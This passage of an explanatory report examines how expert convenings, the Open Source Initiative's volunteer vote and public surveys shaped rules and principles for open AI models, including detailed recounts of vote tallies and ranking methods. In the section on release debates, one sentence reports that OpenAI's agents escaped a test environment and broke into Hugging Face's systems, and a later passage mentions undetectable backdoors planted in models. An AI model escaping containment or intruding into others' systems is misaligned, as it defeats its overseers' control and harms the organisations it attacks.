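The list of 22 disputed topics includes whether developers should release open models progressively, how to assess the models before release, and what to do given that people with a model's weights can remove its guardrails. None of the four agreed points concerns when to release a model.

The appendix also sets out some of the arguments. Supporters of structured access want developers to offer a model under restrictions first, observe the risks, and publish the weights only after a successful audit. Some researchers oppose publishing the most advanced models at all, because attackers could strip out the safeguards and add dangerous abilities. People also disagree about whether developers should build safety training into every open model. Safety training does little against a determined attacker, who can undo it with cheap further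 training, but it may still prevent accidents. Opponents reply that there is no single correct set of values to train in, and that people need a variety of models to represent different cultures.

In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, published a paper that brought together experts with a wide range of views. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division throughout, separating "emerging consensus" from "key questions". More than a dozen people are named as its authors, which is a stronger endorsement than attending a meeting. They include Elizabeth Seger, whose earlier work Basdevant and colleagues cite as an example of the case for restricting access. The paper's central claim about release is that the ideological conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding, so the debate could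 move past a choice between the two.

That may well have been true among these authors, but the political conflict came back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the intrusion. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* describes the public debate that followed, in which dozens of technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open models prematurely.

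People who reject a choice between open and closed can also support very different rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects that choice, but concludes that developers should open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". The Princeton–Stanford organisers had asked for evidence too, but mainly of the extra harm that open models cause. The two positions differ on who has to prove their case. When the evidence is thin, the first favours keeping the weights private, while the second gives a government little reason to intervene.

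Cornell Tech handled disagreement differently at a two-day workshop in March 2024, funded by the National Science Foundation. The report, *Open Source Generative AI* (2024), describes itself as a summary of common thoughts rather than a consensus, and does not attribute individual comments. For example, it records that some participants thought fears about bioweapon information were overstated, while others wanted active research on reducing that risk. Readers cannot tell how many people held each view.

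### A research agenda for safety

The second Columbia Convening, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, dealt with safety. Mozilla and Columbia hosted it, and the French government's AI Action Summit co-sponsored it. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* describes how a working group of twelve spent six weeks preparing a 40-page "backgrounder" and helping to design the sessions. More than 45 people then met for a day with a professional facilitator. The five tracks became the five parts of the research agenda:

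- what current lists of harms and definitions of safety leave out;
- safety tools for open AI systems;
- the future of content filters;
- the risks of agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf;
- ways for affected communities to contribute to safety systems.

The agenda kept the session headings, so preparation for the meeting heavily shaped it. Participants could add content to a track but had less opportunity to replace one.

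In the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) listed the tools available for several kinds of harm at each stage after a model's initial training, from fine-tuning data to monitoring, which showed where developers had none. For child safety, they found no open benchmark for testing a model. The main filters compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so they miss newly generated images. Researchers also struggle to share data for better tools, because possessing the material is illegal and there is no clear legal safe harbour for such work.

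These findings are more specific than most of what the visioning workshop produced, and people could act on them. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains open-source safety tools. The proceedings list twenty authors, who also recognise the wider group of participants as co-authors. This is generous, but it doesn't show that every participant approved the final text, which the authors updated in April 2025.

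### What agreement costs

Experts can agree most easily when they leave subjects out. The safety proceedings concentrate on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. François and colleagues exclude highly skilled attacks on AI systems, most changes to initial training, wider social effects such as those on jobs, and the question of who should be accountable for harm and compensate the victims. The focus is reasonable because debates about openness tend to concentrate on malicious use and neglect careless deployment, which causes many of today's problems. But the proceedings offer little help with a decision like the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the main worry was hacking and Moonshot's main safeguard was to remove material from the training data.

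Vague wording can also let people who disagree accept the same guidance. Tiwari's readout has 13 policy recommendations, including one for an updated legal framework that "distinguishes between the responsibilities of different actors", but it does not specify who would be liable for what. Both the people in the visioning workshop who wanted a safe harbour for open developers and those who wanted to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm could accept that sentence. The workshop kept both proposals, so a legislator can at least see the choice. Tiwari also recommends legally required risk assessments for "certain AI applications", without naming any.

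Some of the agreement also comes from who was invited. François and two colleagues from Mozilla had drafted an open letter in 2023 calling openness an antidote to AI's dangers, and more than 1,800 people signed it. The Columbia meetings grew out of that coalition. Some people were also involved in several meetings. Sayash Kapoor helped to organise the Princeton–Stanford workshop, co-wrote the first Columbia proceedings and joined the working group for the second. Klyman wrote the recap of the first workshop, reviewed Tiwari's readout and co-wrote the safety proceedings. This overlap helps ideas spread, but it also makes similar conclusions from several meetings weaker evidence of a broad consensus than if separate groups had reached them.

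Some sharp disagreements remain in the final text. The safety proceedings criticise the use of foundation models to select military targets and name Meta among the companies willing to supply the US government for national security purposes, although one author worked at Meta. In the research agenda, however, this criticism becomes part of a general question about what definitions of safety leave out.

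A common vocabulary is still useful, even to people who agree on little else. If a company calls its model open, critics can ask about the data, the code and the licence separately, and everyone can check the answers. A legislator who wants to restrict "open models" has to decide whether to target published weights, published training data or hosted services. If two regulators describe the same release in the same terms but reach opposite decisions, an outsider can see that they disagree about acceptable risk rather than the facts.

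The Columbia group's list of components cannot serve as a standard for developers to meet, because the group declined to decide which components are compulsory. The Open Source Initiative asked volunteers to vote on which ones to require.

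## Voting on what an open model must disclose

The vote was one step in a process that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began in 2022 with podcasts, panels and webinars. In autumn 2023 it hired Mer Joyce, founder of the consultancy Do Big Good, to run the rest of the process as co-design, which means writing a standard with the people it concerns. More than 50 volunteers took part. OSI had proposed finishing in 2025, but its partners thought that was too slow, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The most serious objections came a few weeks before that deadline.

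### Four freedoms and four systems

OSI started from the free software movement's four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a program. In late 2023, people at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa rewrote them for AI. They specified that nobody should need permission to use a system, that studying it includes inspecting its components, and that modifying it includes changing its output.

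The organisers did not ask these participants to make their names public, which OSI later called an omission in transparency. People who could not travel objected that the meetings excluded them, so OSI moved the next phase online after one more session in San Jose.

The freedoms do not specify what a developer has to publish. For ordinary software, OSI requires the source code, which it describes as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so the equivalent for a model could be the weights, the code that trained them, the training data or some combination. After months of discussion had not resolved the question, OSI asked volunteers to examine four actual systems.

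Pythia is a family of permissively licensed language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. BLOOM came from a research project that published a lot of detail but restricted how people could use the model. Llama 2, Meta's commercial model, had a restrictive licence and less published science. OSI included OpenCV, an open source computer vision library, to cover machine learning outside generative AI.

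Each system had its own working group, which included one or two of the system's creators or advisers. Members voted on a list of components from the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, deciding whether people needed each one to use, study, modify or share the system, so one person could give a component up to four votes. They initialed their votes on a public spreadsheet.

The groups may have answered slightly different questions. The instructions asked what a person needs in order to do something with the system, such as give it an input and get an output. But *Report from OpenCV working group* records that the group agreed members should vote according to their own "openness preferences and beliefs". Four of them voted that people need the training data to use OpenCV, while nobody in the Pythia or Llama 2 groups voted that way about their systems. Anyone can run a trained model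 without its training data, so these four votes probably expressed a view about what developers ought to publish.

Some forum members also asked why OSI was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences were not open source, when the French company Mistral had released models under an open source licence. OSI replied that licences were irrelevant because the groups were identifying components, and that they would learn little from adding Mistral.

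### The counting rule

Joyce added up each component's votes across the four freedoms and the four groups, then compared the total with the mean. Open Source Initiative's *Mer Joyce*, a profile of the facilitator, gives most of the rule, and an OSI post on the forum supplies the middle class:

μ = total votes for all components ÷ number of components

| Votes for a component | Class |
|---|---|
| Above 2μ | Required |
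| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required |
| μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required |
| Below 0.5μ | Not required |

Joyce posted the results in March 2024 as *Report on working group recommendations*. The votes placed the training datasets in the "maybe required" category. A participant asked where OSI would draw the line between the middle categories, and Joyce replied that the next draft drew it after "likely required", because the votes dropped considerably there. The draft therefore did not require the training data. OSI later acknowledged that it had drawn this line "arbitrarily", to see whether a definition that didn't require the data would let in models that were clearly not open source.

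### The minus votes

In September 2024, a forum member posting as samj recounted the votes. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *We heard you*, OSI had given the training datasets 20 votes, but samj found 28 in the groups' own reports. The difference came from the Llama 2 group, whose members could vote −1 for "not necessary" as well as +1 and 0. Joyce had dropped the −1 option for the other three groups because it complicated the voting, but the combined count still included the Llama 2 group's minus votes, which could cancel votes from the other groups.

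For the training data, five of the eight cancelled votes concerned the freedom to use the system, two concerned studying it and one concerned sharing it. A member who believed that nobody needs the training data to run Llama 2 could vote −1 under "use" and so cancel another person's vote that people need the data to study BLOOM.

The Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, and some forum members suspected that Meta had captured the process. The recount gives that theory little support. By samj's count, Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris had cast 49 minus votes across all components, more than everyone else combined. This astonished Zacchiroli, who had consistently voted that people need the training data to study and modify a model.

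OSI conceded in *We heard you* that samj was right, said that every −1 should count as 0, and apologised. In a later account of the process, OSI added that the corrected count gave the same results.

Readers can check this against the public tallies. In *We heard you*, samj listed the votes for every component, excluding minus votes, for a total of 529. Some groups had voted on training, validation and testing code as one item and others as three, and evaluation results appeared under two names. Merging these rows leaves 23 components, so the mean is μ = 529 ÷ 23 = 23 votes per component. The table applies the rule to some of these components.

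| Component | Votes | Votes ÷ μ | Class after the recount | Class published in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing code | 46 | 2.00 | On the line between required and likely required | Required |
| Inference code, which runs the trained model | 43 | 1.87 | Likely required | Required |
| Model parameters (the weights) | 42 | 1.83 | Likely required | Required |
| Model architecture | 37 | 1.61 | Likely required | Required |
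| Data preprocessing code, which turns raw data into training material | 35 | 1.52 | Likely required | Likely required |
| Training datasets | 28 | 1.22 | Maybe required | Maybe required |
| Model card, a short description of the model | 15 | 0.65 | Likely not required | Likely not required |

Several classes change, but no component in the table crosses the cutoff after "likely required", so OSI was right about the decision. The training data is also in a stronger position than before. With samj's 92 minus votes included, the mean (μ) would have been 19, barely below the training data's 20 votes.

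The result for data preprocessing code depends on how the components are grouped. OSI's published list merges two more rows, for software libraries and supporting tools. That leaves 22 components and raises μ to about 24, which puts preprocessing code at 1.46μ, in the same class as the training data. By this count, the draft would not have required either the preprocessing code or the training data.

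### What the rule measures

The rule compares components with each other rather than with a fixed level of support, such as a majority. This has two odd consequences, regardless of how the volunteers voted.

If every volunteer voted for every component under every freedom, all the components would have the same score. That score would also be the mean, so each component would be "maybe required", which is below OSI's cutoff, and the definition would require nothing. More generally, fewer than half of the components can ever be "required". If k of the n components each have more than twice the mean μ, together they have more than 2kμ votes. The total is nμ, so k must be less than n/2.

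Adding unpopular components to the list can also move others into a higher category. If the list had included six more items that nobody voted for, μ would have fallen from 23 to 529 ÷ 29, or about 18.2. With the same 28 votes, training data would then have exceeded 1.5μ and become "likely required" and part of the definition.

Adding the freedoms together causes a further problem, because a component that people need for only one freedom can collect at most a quarter of the possible votes. The groups' own tables, without the minus votes, give these totals:

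| Component | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| Model parameters | 10 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 42 |

More volunteers thought that studying a model requires its training data than thought it requires its weights. The weights got more votes overall because they are useful for the other freedoms. If each freedom is essential, as the definition holds, it would make more sense to ask whether a component is necessary for any one of them. The existing votes are not enough to determine which components that method would have required, because OSI would still have needed to decide how many votes make a component necessary.

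### Consensus or a political decision

Samj argued that voting was the wrong method for a technical question in any case. He proposed instead the "rough consensus" used by the engineers who write internet standards. Under this practice, the group must consider an objection and explain why other matters outweigh it before overriding it, and a majority vote is not enough. Samj thought OSI had not done this for the training data.

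Zacchiroli considered the voting details mostly a distraction. He thought the groups had split roughly evenly on the data, and that OSI was entitled to make the political decision to leave it out as long as it did not claim a consensus. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, agreed that there had been no consensus. He wrote that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" but was meant to include a wide range of interests, and that the vote had only supplied a hypothesis to test.

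This is a reasonable use for a small vote among volunteers. But OSI's *Mer Joyce* profile, published during drafting, described the vote and then called the definition "the end result", which would have encouraged readers to think the definition's authority came from the vote. *Feedback Report* collected nine participants' views after the release. One wrote that the vote was not very meaningful and had reduced the credibility of the process, while others praised the process for its pace and openness.

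Some companies complained to OSI that drafts appeared too quickly, and too publicly, for their representatives to get an official position approved. OSI accepted in its list of lessons that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus, and recommended a longer timeline and other ways of reaching agreement next time.

### Trial reviews of 13 systems

Volunteers tested Maffulli's hypothesis mostly in May 2024. They checked 13 systems whose developers described them as open against drafts of the definition, looking for each required component and its legal terms.

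Most reviewers could not finish. *Initial Report on Definition Validation* explains that the documents were scattered across code repositories, technical reports and blog posts, and that reviewers could not always tell which document belonged to which component. Two Google employees who reviewed OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, did not feel equipped to judge whether the terms for anything other than software complied with open source principles. The earlier working groups had included people who built the systems, but the new reviewers mostly worked without them. OSI concluded that it should keep approving licences and not try to certify models.

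OSI had also decided in advance that its definition should include Pythia and exclude Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok. Testing a definition on clear cases is a sensible way to check whether it fits how people use a word. But this test compared each draft with the drafters' own judgement about those cases, so critics who thought that no model without published data should qualify had no reason to accept it.

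Maffulli reported that, in the reviews, developers who released their training and data processing code also tended to release their datasets. This could help either side, because it made requiring the code an effective filter even without requiring the data. It also meant a data requirement might have excluded few of the models that OSI wanted to include, at least as long as their datasets stayed legally available.

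### The case for requiring the training data

BigDATAwire (2024) reported on the day of the release that Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, argued that data is the source code of a model, or at least a significant part of it. Training code turns data into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. On this view, a developer who publishes the weights but withholds the data has published only the equivalent of the compiled program.

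The training data matters most for studying a model. A hospital can use the weights alone to measure how often a diagnostic model misses a disease in older women, but it needs the data to find out whether the training set had too few older women or the wrong labels for their scans. Forum members also raised security concerns. Cryptographers have proved that a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect by examining the model, and critics argued that only the full data would let outsiders rebuild the model and compare the two versions. But OSI points out that the original developers often struggle to repeat a training run reliably, so a difference between the versions would not prove tampering.

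OSI instead asks for enough information that "a skilled person" could build a "substantially equivalent" system. Julia Ferraioli criticised the term "skilled person" as vague, according to a forum discussion of *Explaining the concept of Data information*. Checking whether a system is "substantially equivalent" is expensive, because the only sure way is to train the model again. One participant in the trial reviews asked for an example, even a toy one, of somebody rebuilding a qualifying model from its published components. Maffulli replied that the reviews were meant to test whether the information was sufficient, but most reviewers never got far enough to find out.

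Some critics also thought that OSI had written its definition to fit the models it wanted to include. Barker (2024) argues that large language models need more text than all truly open datasets can supply, so developers scrape the internet without asking authors and cannot legally redistribute the result. A strict data requirement would have excluded such models, and in Barker's view this is why OSI did not adopt one. A member of the forum argued that a standard can describe what developers do now or give them something to work towards, and that one that lets them hide their data gives them little reason to disclose it.

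### The case for requiring information about the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) answers the argument about source code by applying the test of which form is preferred for making modifications. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it accepts that training data is important for studying a model but denies that practitioners necessarily use it to modify one. Someone who adapts a model usually fine-tunes the existing weights on new examples without using the original dataset. The votes under "modify" fit this account, since training data received only half as many as the weights.

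Another argument against requiring the release of training data is legal. Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* cites the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, which was taken offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan, but was in dispute in the United States and uncertain in the European Union. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and a court order to remove the dataset might end the open source status of the model and every application built on it. The label would then depend on lawsuits in several countries, which would make it of little use to someone choosing a model.

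Some data should also stay private. Hospitals cannot publish their patients' records, and community rules restrict the sharing of much Indigenous knowledge. In federated learning, a model learns from data that stays on many separate machines, so there may be no combined dataset to publish. In Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla asked how developers could distribute data they may not hold the rights to.

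OSI's last argument concerns competition. Closed developers probably train on much of the same disputed material, but this is hard to prove because they do not disclose their data. A strict rule would put the legal risk on developers who are honest about their sources. OSI also believes it would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on fully open data. A forum member who opposed any data requirement gave Pythia as an example. Its developers shared the whole dataset, but parts of it were not under open licences, so a rule requiring openly licensed data would have excluded every language model in the working groups.

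In response to the criticism, OSI strengthened the wording between the drafts and the final version. The definition now distinguishes four kinds of training data:

| Kind of data | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it remains available | Say in full where to find it |
| Obtainable | Anyone can get it, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
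| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it, for reasons it can explain, such as privacy | Describe it in detail |

A developer cannot keep data secret merely because it is commercially valuable. But the developer decides which data is unshareable, and OSI does not review individual systems, so somebody else would have to notice a false claim without access to the data.

### Where the two sides part

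A weakness in OSI's argument about modification is that it also applies to training code, which OSI requires developers to release. People have made thousands of versions of Llama without its training data or training code. If fine-tuning is the test, the weights and the code to run them are nearly enough, and most open-weight models would qualify once their licences allowed it. OSI requires the training code so that people can also rebuild a model from scratch, but they need data for that too. OSI says they can substitute similar data. This may work for a model trained on ordinary web pages, but it is much less convincing for one whose abilities come from a unique collection of medical scans.

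Some good models cannot publish their data for privacy reasons, but that does not mean they should be called "open source". The Free Software Foundation, which first wrote down the four freedoms for software, takes this view. *What is Open Source AI* (Maffulli, 2025) quotes its position that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. The foundation would still call the application as a whole "nonfree", but using it could be "ethically excusable". Under that approach, a hospital that withholds patient data has done nothing wrong, and users still learn from the label that they cannot inspect everything. OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine, so it prefers a definition that such a hospital can meet. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another free software organisation, was unsure whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available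 data, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

Zacchiroli suggested two labels, a stricter one for models released with their training data and a looser one for models released without it. This would have given each side most of what it wanted and given users more information than a single label. OSI insisted on a yes-or-no definition, like the one it has for software.

### The workshop on training data

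OSI held a meeting specifically about the data on 10 and 11 October 2024 in Paris, with 18 experts from 15 countries. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a think tank, had written a draft paper, and the participants' comments on it led to three topics: how to design, license and regulate datasets. On the first day, the participants collected proposals on sticky notes and voted on which to prioritise. On the second day, small groups worked out the proposals in detail.

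*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) calls for two changes. First, people who want open AI should consider data commons, which a community governs, as well as open data that anyone can take. Second, they should involve more people than model developers and dataset creators. Both changes could reduce the conflict over the definition, because a community that can set conditions may agree to share data it would never publish unconditionally.

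The meeting came too late to affect version 1.0. OSI had already published a release candidate, and it launched the definition on 28 October, less than three weeks after the meeting ended. The definition did not depend on the paper, which OSI described as complementary. By the time the experts met to work on making more data available in future, OSI had almost decided whether to require it now.

### Which models passed and who uses the definition

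The trial reviews led to three lists, which OSI describes as part of a learning process and not as certifications:

- Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project passed.
- BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass, or probably would, with different licences or legal terms.
- Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

These verdicts rest on uneven evidence. One volunteer reviewed T5, and LLM360 assessed its own models. OSI gave no verdict on three of the 13 systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking). StarCoder2 has a verdict but is not among the 13. During drafting, OSI wrote that Falcon would fail even with an open licence because its developers did not share enough information about the data. Mixtral failed at least partly because its data preprocessing code was not under an approved licence, and that was the component whose place in the definition depended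 on how OSI grouped the rows of the vote.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted the stable version to have endorsements from at least five representatives of each of its six stakeholder groups, according to its process page. The supporters at launch included EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg and the French government's digital directorate. The list has only two organisations under "subjects", meaning people affected by AI systems, and no separate headings for regulators or licence creators. Some of the 13 individual endorsers may have filled these gaps. One of the 13 was Zacchiroli, who had thought the draft was potentially a good definition with the wrong name.

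Meta immediately rejected OSI's definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). The definition therefore works only if customers, journalists and governments use it to challenge companies that call their models open source. Two years later, all sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's comparison lacked the data information the definition requires. Mozilla endorsed the definition early but now promotes a framework that describes degrees of openness, and the G7 governments have their own labels.

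OSI has always expected to revise the definition. In January 2025 Maffulli called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and proposed to collect its major problems that year and fix them by the last quarter of 2026. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a post from 10 November, reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, the date of Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a post about a talk on the state of open source AI.

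## Asking people to rank AI principles

The Open Source Initiative's volunteers voted on what a developer must publish. Researchers who want to know how a model should behave usually ask people about general principles instead, such as "prevent harm" or "respect privacy". People can rate principles by scoring each one separately, or rank them, which forces a choice about which matters more. The two methods can give different results even when the same people answer both.

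### The survey on the Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, used both methods to test their Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles they wrote to guide the model's answers on controversial subjects. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers recruited 163 Swiss residents through the survey website Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The statistics cover only the roughly 88% of respondents who passed a basic attention check.

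In the rating task, respondents read the full text of each article, in random order, and judged to what extent AI chatbots should follow it, choosing from five answers that ranged from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". In the ranking task, they dragged the eleven principles into order, with the highest priorities for chatbots at the top.

The developers summarised the ratings with an agreement rate that leaves out neutral answers:

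agreement rate = "yes" answers ÷ ("yes" answers + "no" answers)

The table compares the rates they printed with the rates that follow from the answer columns of the same table.

| Article | "Always" answers | Agreement, printed | Agreement, recalculated | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response Quality | 75.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | Middle |
| 2. Knowledge and Reasoning Standards | 87.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% | First, by far |
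| 3. Respectful Communication | 70.3% | 95.4% | 96.1% | Middle |
| 4. Preventing Harm | 91.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% | High |
| 5. Resolving Value Conflicts | 67.6% | 97.5% | 98.3% | Low |
| 6. Professional Competence Boundaries | 61.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% | Middle |
| 7. Collective Decision-Making | 61.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% | Low |
| 8. Autonomy and Personal Boundaries | 72.6% | 96.4% | 96.0% | Middle |
| 9. Long-term Orientation and Sustainability | 59.5% | 93.6% | 95.2% | Low |
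| 10. Human Agency | 70.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | High |
| 11. AI Identity and Limits | 66.1% | 95.8% | 96.4% | Middle |

The agreement rates differ little between articles. The reported average is 97.3%, and the lowest rate, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice, is above 92%. In a survey of this size, the margin of error for a rate near 95% is about three points either way, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The "always" answers vary more, but the average respondent gave that answer to about eight of the eleven articles.

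"Preventing Harm" had the most "always" answers, but "Knowledge and Reasoning Standards" came first in the ranking. These results are compatible because "always" means a person would allow no exceptions. Someone may want a chatbot never to help with violence but still put accuracy first, since few questions involve violence and any answer can be wrong. "Human Agency" also ranked high, although five other articles had more "always" answers.

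Some of the printed figures are wrong or at least unexplained. For Article 6, 88.1% of respondents answered yes and 5.9% answered no, so the agreement rate should be 93.7%, not 92.6%. The printed rates average 96.4%, not 97.3%, and the recalculated ones average about 96.9%. The number of respondents is also unclear. If 88% of 163 people passed the check, about 143 remained, and each would account for 0.7% of the total. But several table entries are 0.5%, which requires at least 182 respondents. Perhaps 185 people took the survey and 163 (88%) passed, in which case the answer columns include people who failed the check.

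None of these errors affects the finding that respondents approved of the charter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues go further and conclude that it "captures shared Swiss values". The survey is a weak test of that claim because it included only principles from the charter. People readily agree that a chatbot should be accurate, polite and safe, and they might also have rated a rival charter with different priorities highly. A fairer test would have included plausible principles that the developers had rejected.

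### What ratings and rankings leave out

A ranking cannot show whether people accept the principles at all. Someone who considers all eleven articles essential and someone who considers them all useless can submit the same order. A ranking also doesn't show how much more important a person considers one article than the next.

Ratings can show that people accept a principle, but respondents can rate every principle as important without giving any up. In an early survey for *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models*, Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald (2023) invited 66 experts to rate 37 principles for a model's answers, and seven replied. Most principles had a median rating of "important" or "very important", which is little help to a developer who has to choose between them. The medians also hid disagreement, since the ratings of some principles spanned the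 whole scale.

Researchers can work out relative priorities from ratings if people use the scale differently for different principles. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then scored actual answers. Helpfulness, factuality and fluency all averaged between 86 and 90, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings of seven qualities:

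relative priority = (rating − the person's average rating) ÷ the person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the person's ratings are. Suppose one person gives three qualities 95, 90 and 85, and another gives them 60, 50 and 40. Both have relative priorities of 1, 0 and −1. This calculation corrects for people who give high scores generously, but the second person may care less about all three qualities, and the relative priorities would not show it. Thirty-three participants gave all seven qualities the same rating, so they have no relative priorities. A ranking task would have made them choose an order, but that order might have been arbitrary.

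### Combining the rankings of many people

Organisers who have collected rankings still need a rule for turning them into one list, and different rules can produce different winners. Suppose nine people rank openness (O), safety (S) and fairness (F) as principles for releasing a model:

- Four people rank them O, S, F.
- Three people rank them S, F, O.
- Two people rank them F, S, O.

Three common rules give three different orders.

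| Rule | Count | Combined order |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | O 4, S 3, F 2 | O, S, F |
| Borda count: 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third | S 12, O 8, F 7 | S, O, F |
| Pairwise majorities | S beats O 5–4; S beats F 7–2; F beats O 5–4 | S, F, O |

The same rankings put openness first, second or last, depending on the counting rule. Openness wins on first choices because four people chose it, while the other five split between safety and fairness. That count leaves out the fact that all five ranked openness last. The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking and puts openness second, behind safety, which nobody ranked last. Under pairwise majorities, which compare the principles two at a time, openness comes last because it loses to both safety and fairness.

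The Apertus developers averaged each article's position across respondents. This always gives the same order as a Borda count, in which each place higher in a respondent's ranking is worth one more point. An article can therefore rank high overall if many people placed it fairly high, even if few placed it first.

Majority preferences between pairs of principles can also form a cycle, so that no single ranking agrees with all of them. If one person ranks openness first, then safety, then fairness, a second ranks safety, fairness, openness, and a third ranks fairness, openness, safety, then openness beats safety, safety beats fairness and fairness beats openness, each by two votes to one.

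Whatever the rule, the combined list looks equally definite whether people largely agreed or not. Kendall's W, a statistic named after Maurice Kendall, measures how much they agreed. For m people who rank n principles without ties:

W = 12D ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Each principle's total is the sum of the positions people gave it, and D is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal, as in the circular example.

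In the example with nine people, openness received first place four times and third place five times, for a total of 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 19. The total is 15 for safety and 20 for fairness, and the average is 18. So D = 1² + (−3)² + 2² = 14, and

W = (12 × 14) ÷ (81 × 24) ≈ 0.09

This is very low, and the average correlation between pairs of the nine people's rankings is slightly negative, at about −0.03. If the organisers reported only that safety won the Borda count, readers might assume a consensus when there are two opposed camps. Reporting W as well would not show whether people were in opposed camps or answering at random, so organisers should also publish how many people gave each ranking.

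### Choosing from a short list

Ranking a long list is tedious, so many surveys ask people to pick a few items instead. In 2025, before a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, organisers asked 734 residents to choose up to two priorities for the country's AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the protection of privacy and personal data as the most popular choice, but puts it at 68% in the summary and 36.4% on the page about the question.

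Both figures can be right, because 68% is a share of respondents and 36.4% is a share of answers. If everyone had chosen data protection and one other option, data protection would have received only 50% of the answers. Dividing 68 by 36.4 gives about 1.87 answers per person, which fits a limit of two. Multiplying the other options' shares of answers by 1.87 gives their rough shares of respondents.

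| Policy priority | Share of answers | Approximate share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | 17% |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | 12% |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | 10% |

People in the same survey also rated their concerns, with quite different results. While 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, only about 17% chose unemployment as a policy priority. Many people evidently worry about jobs but worry more about something else, or doubt that AI policy can do much about jobs. Hacking and other malicious uses caused the most concern (81%), followed by disinformation (77%), both ahead of privacy (65%). But neither hacking nor disinformation was a separate option in the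 question about priorities, so people were not choosing directly between them and data protection.

Another method is to show people two items at a time. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, asked 132 Australian students about software that monitors their attention or emotions. The students rated 18 concerns, then compared six broader ones in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength s:

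probability of choosing A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If privacy has a strength of 3 and fairness a strength of 1, for example, people should choose privacy over fairness 75% of the time. The strengths therefore show how far apart the principles are as well as their order. The students were most concerned about autonomy and privacy, followed by transparency, accuracy, fairness and whether the software would help them learn. They had just watched videos in which software observed a student, which may have brought privacy and control to mind.

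Comparing every pair of the eleven Apertus articles would take 55 questions per person. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked fewer questions by using a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between products with different combinations of features. They showed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia two imaginary AI systems at a time, each with four of eleven ethical principles. Each participant made eleven choices about AI in medicine, lending or education. Overall, people favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, and cared least about sustainability and solidarity.

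The researchers also grouped participants by their patterns of choices. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no specific preference for any principle except responsibility, so we can learn very little about nearly half the sample from the overall order. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and interpret its choices as support for regulatory oversight. That is possible, since people who want someone to be responsible for an AI system may be happy to leave the details to a regulator. But tired participants who chose almost at random would have produced a similar pattern, and the only attention check came at the beginning.

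### How priorities differ between groups

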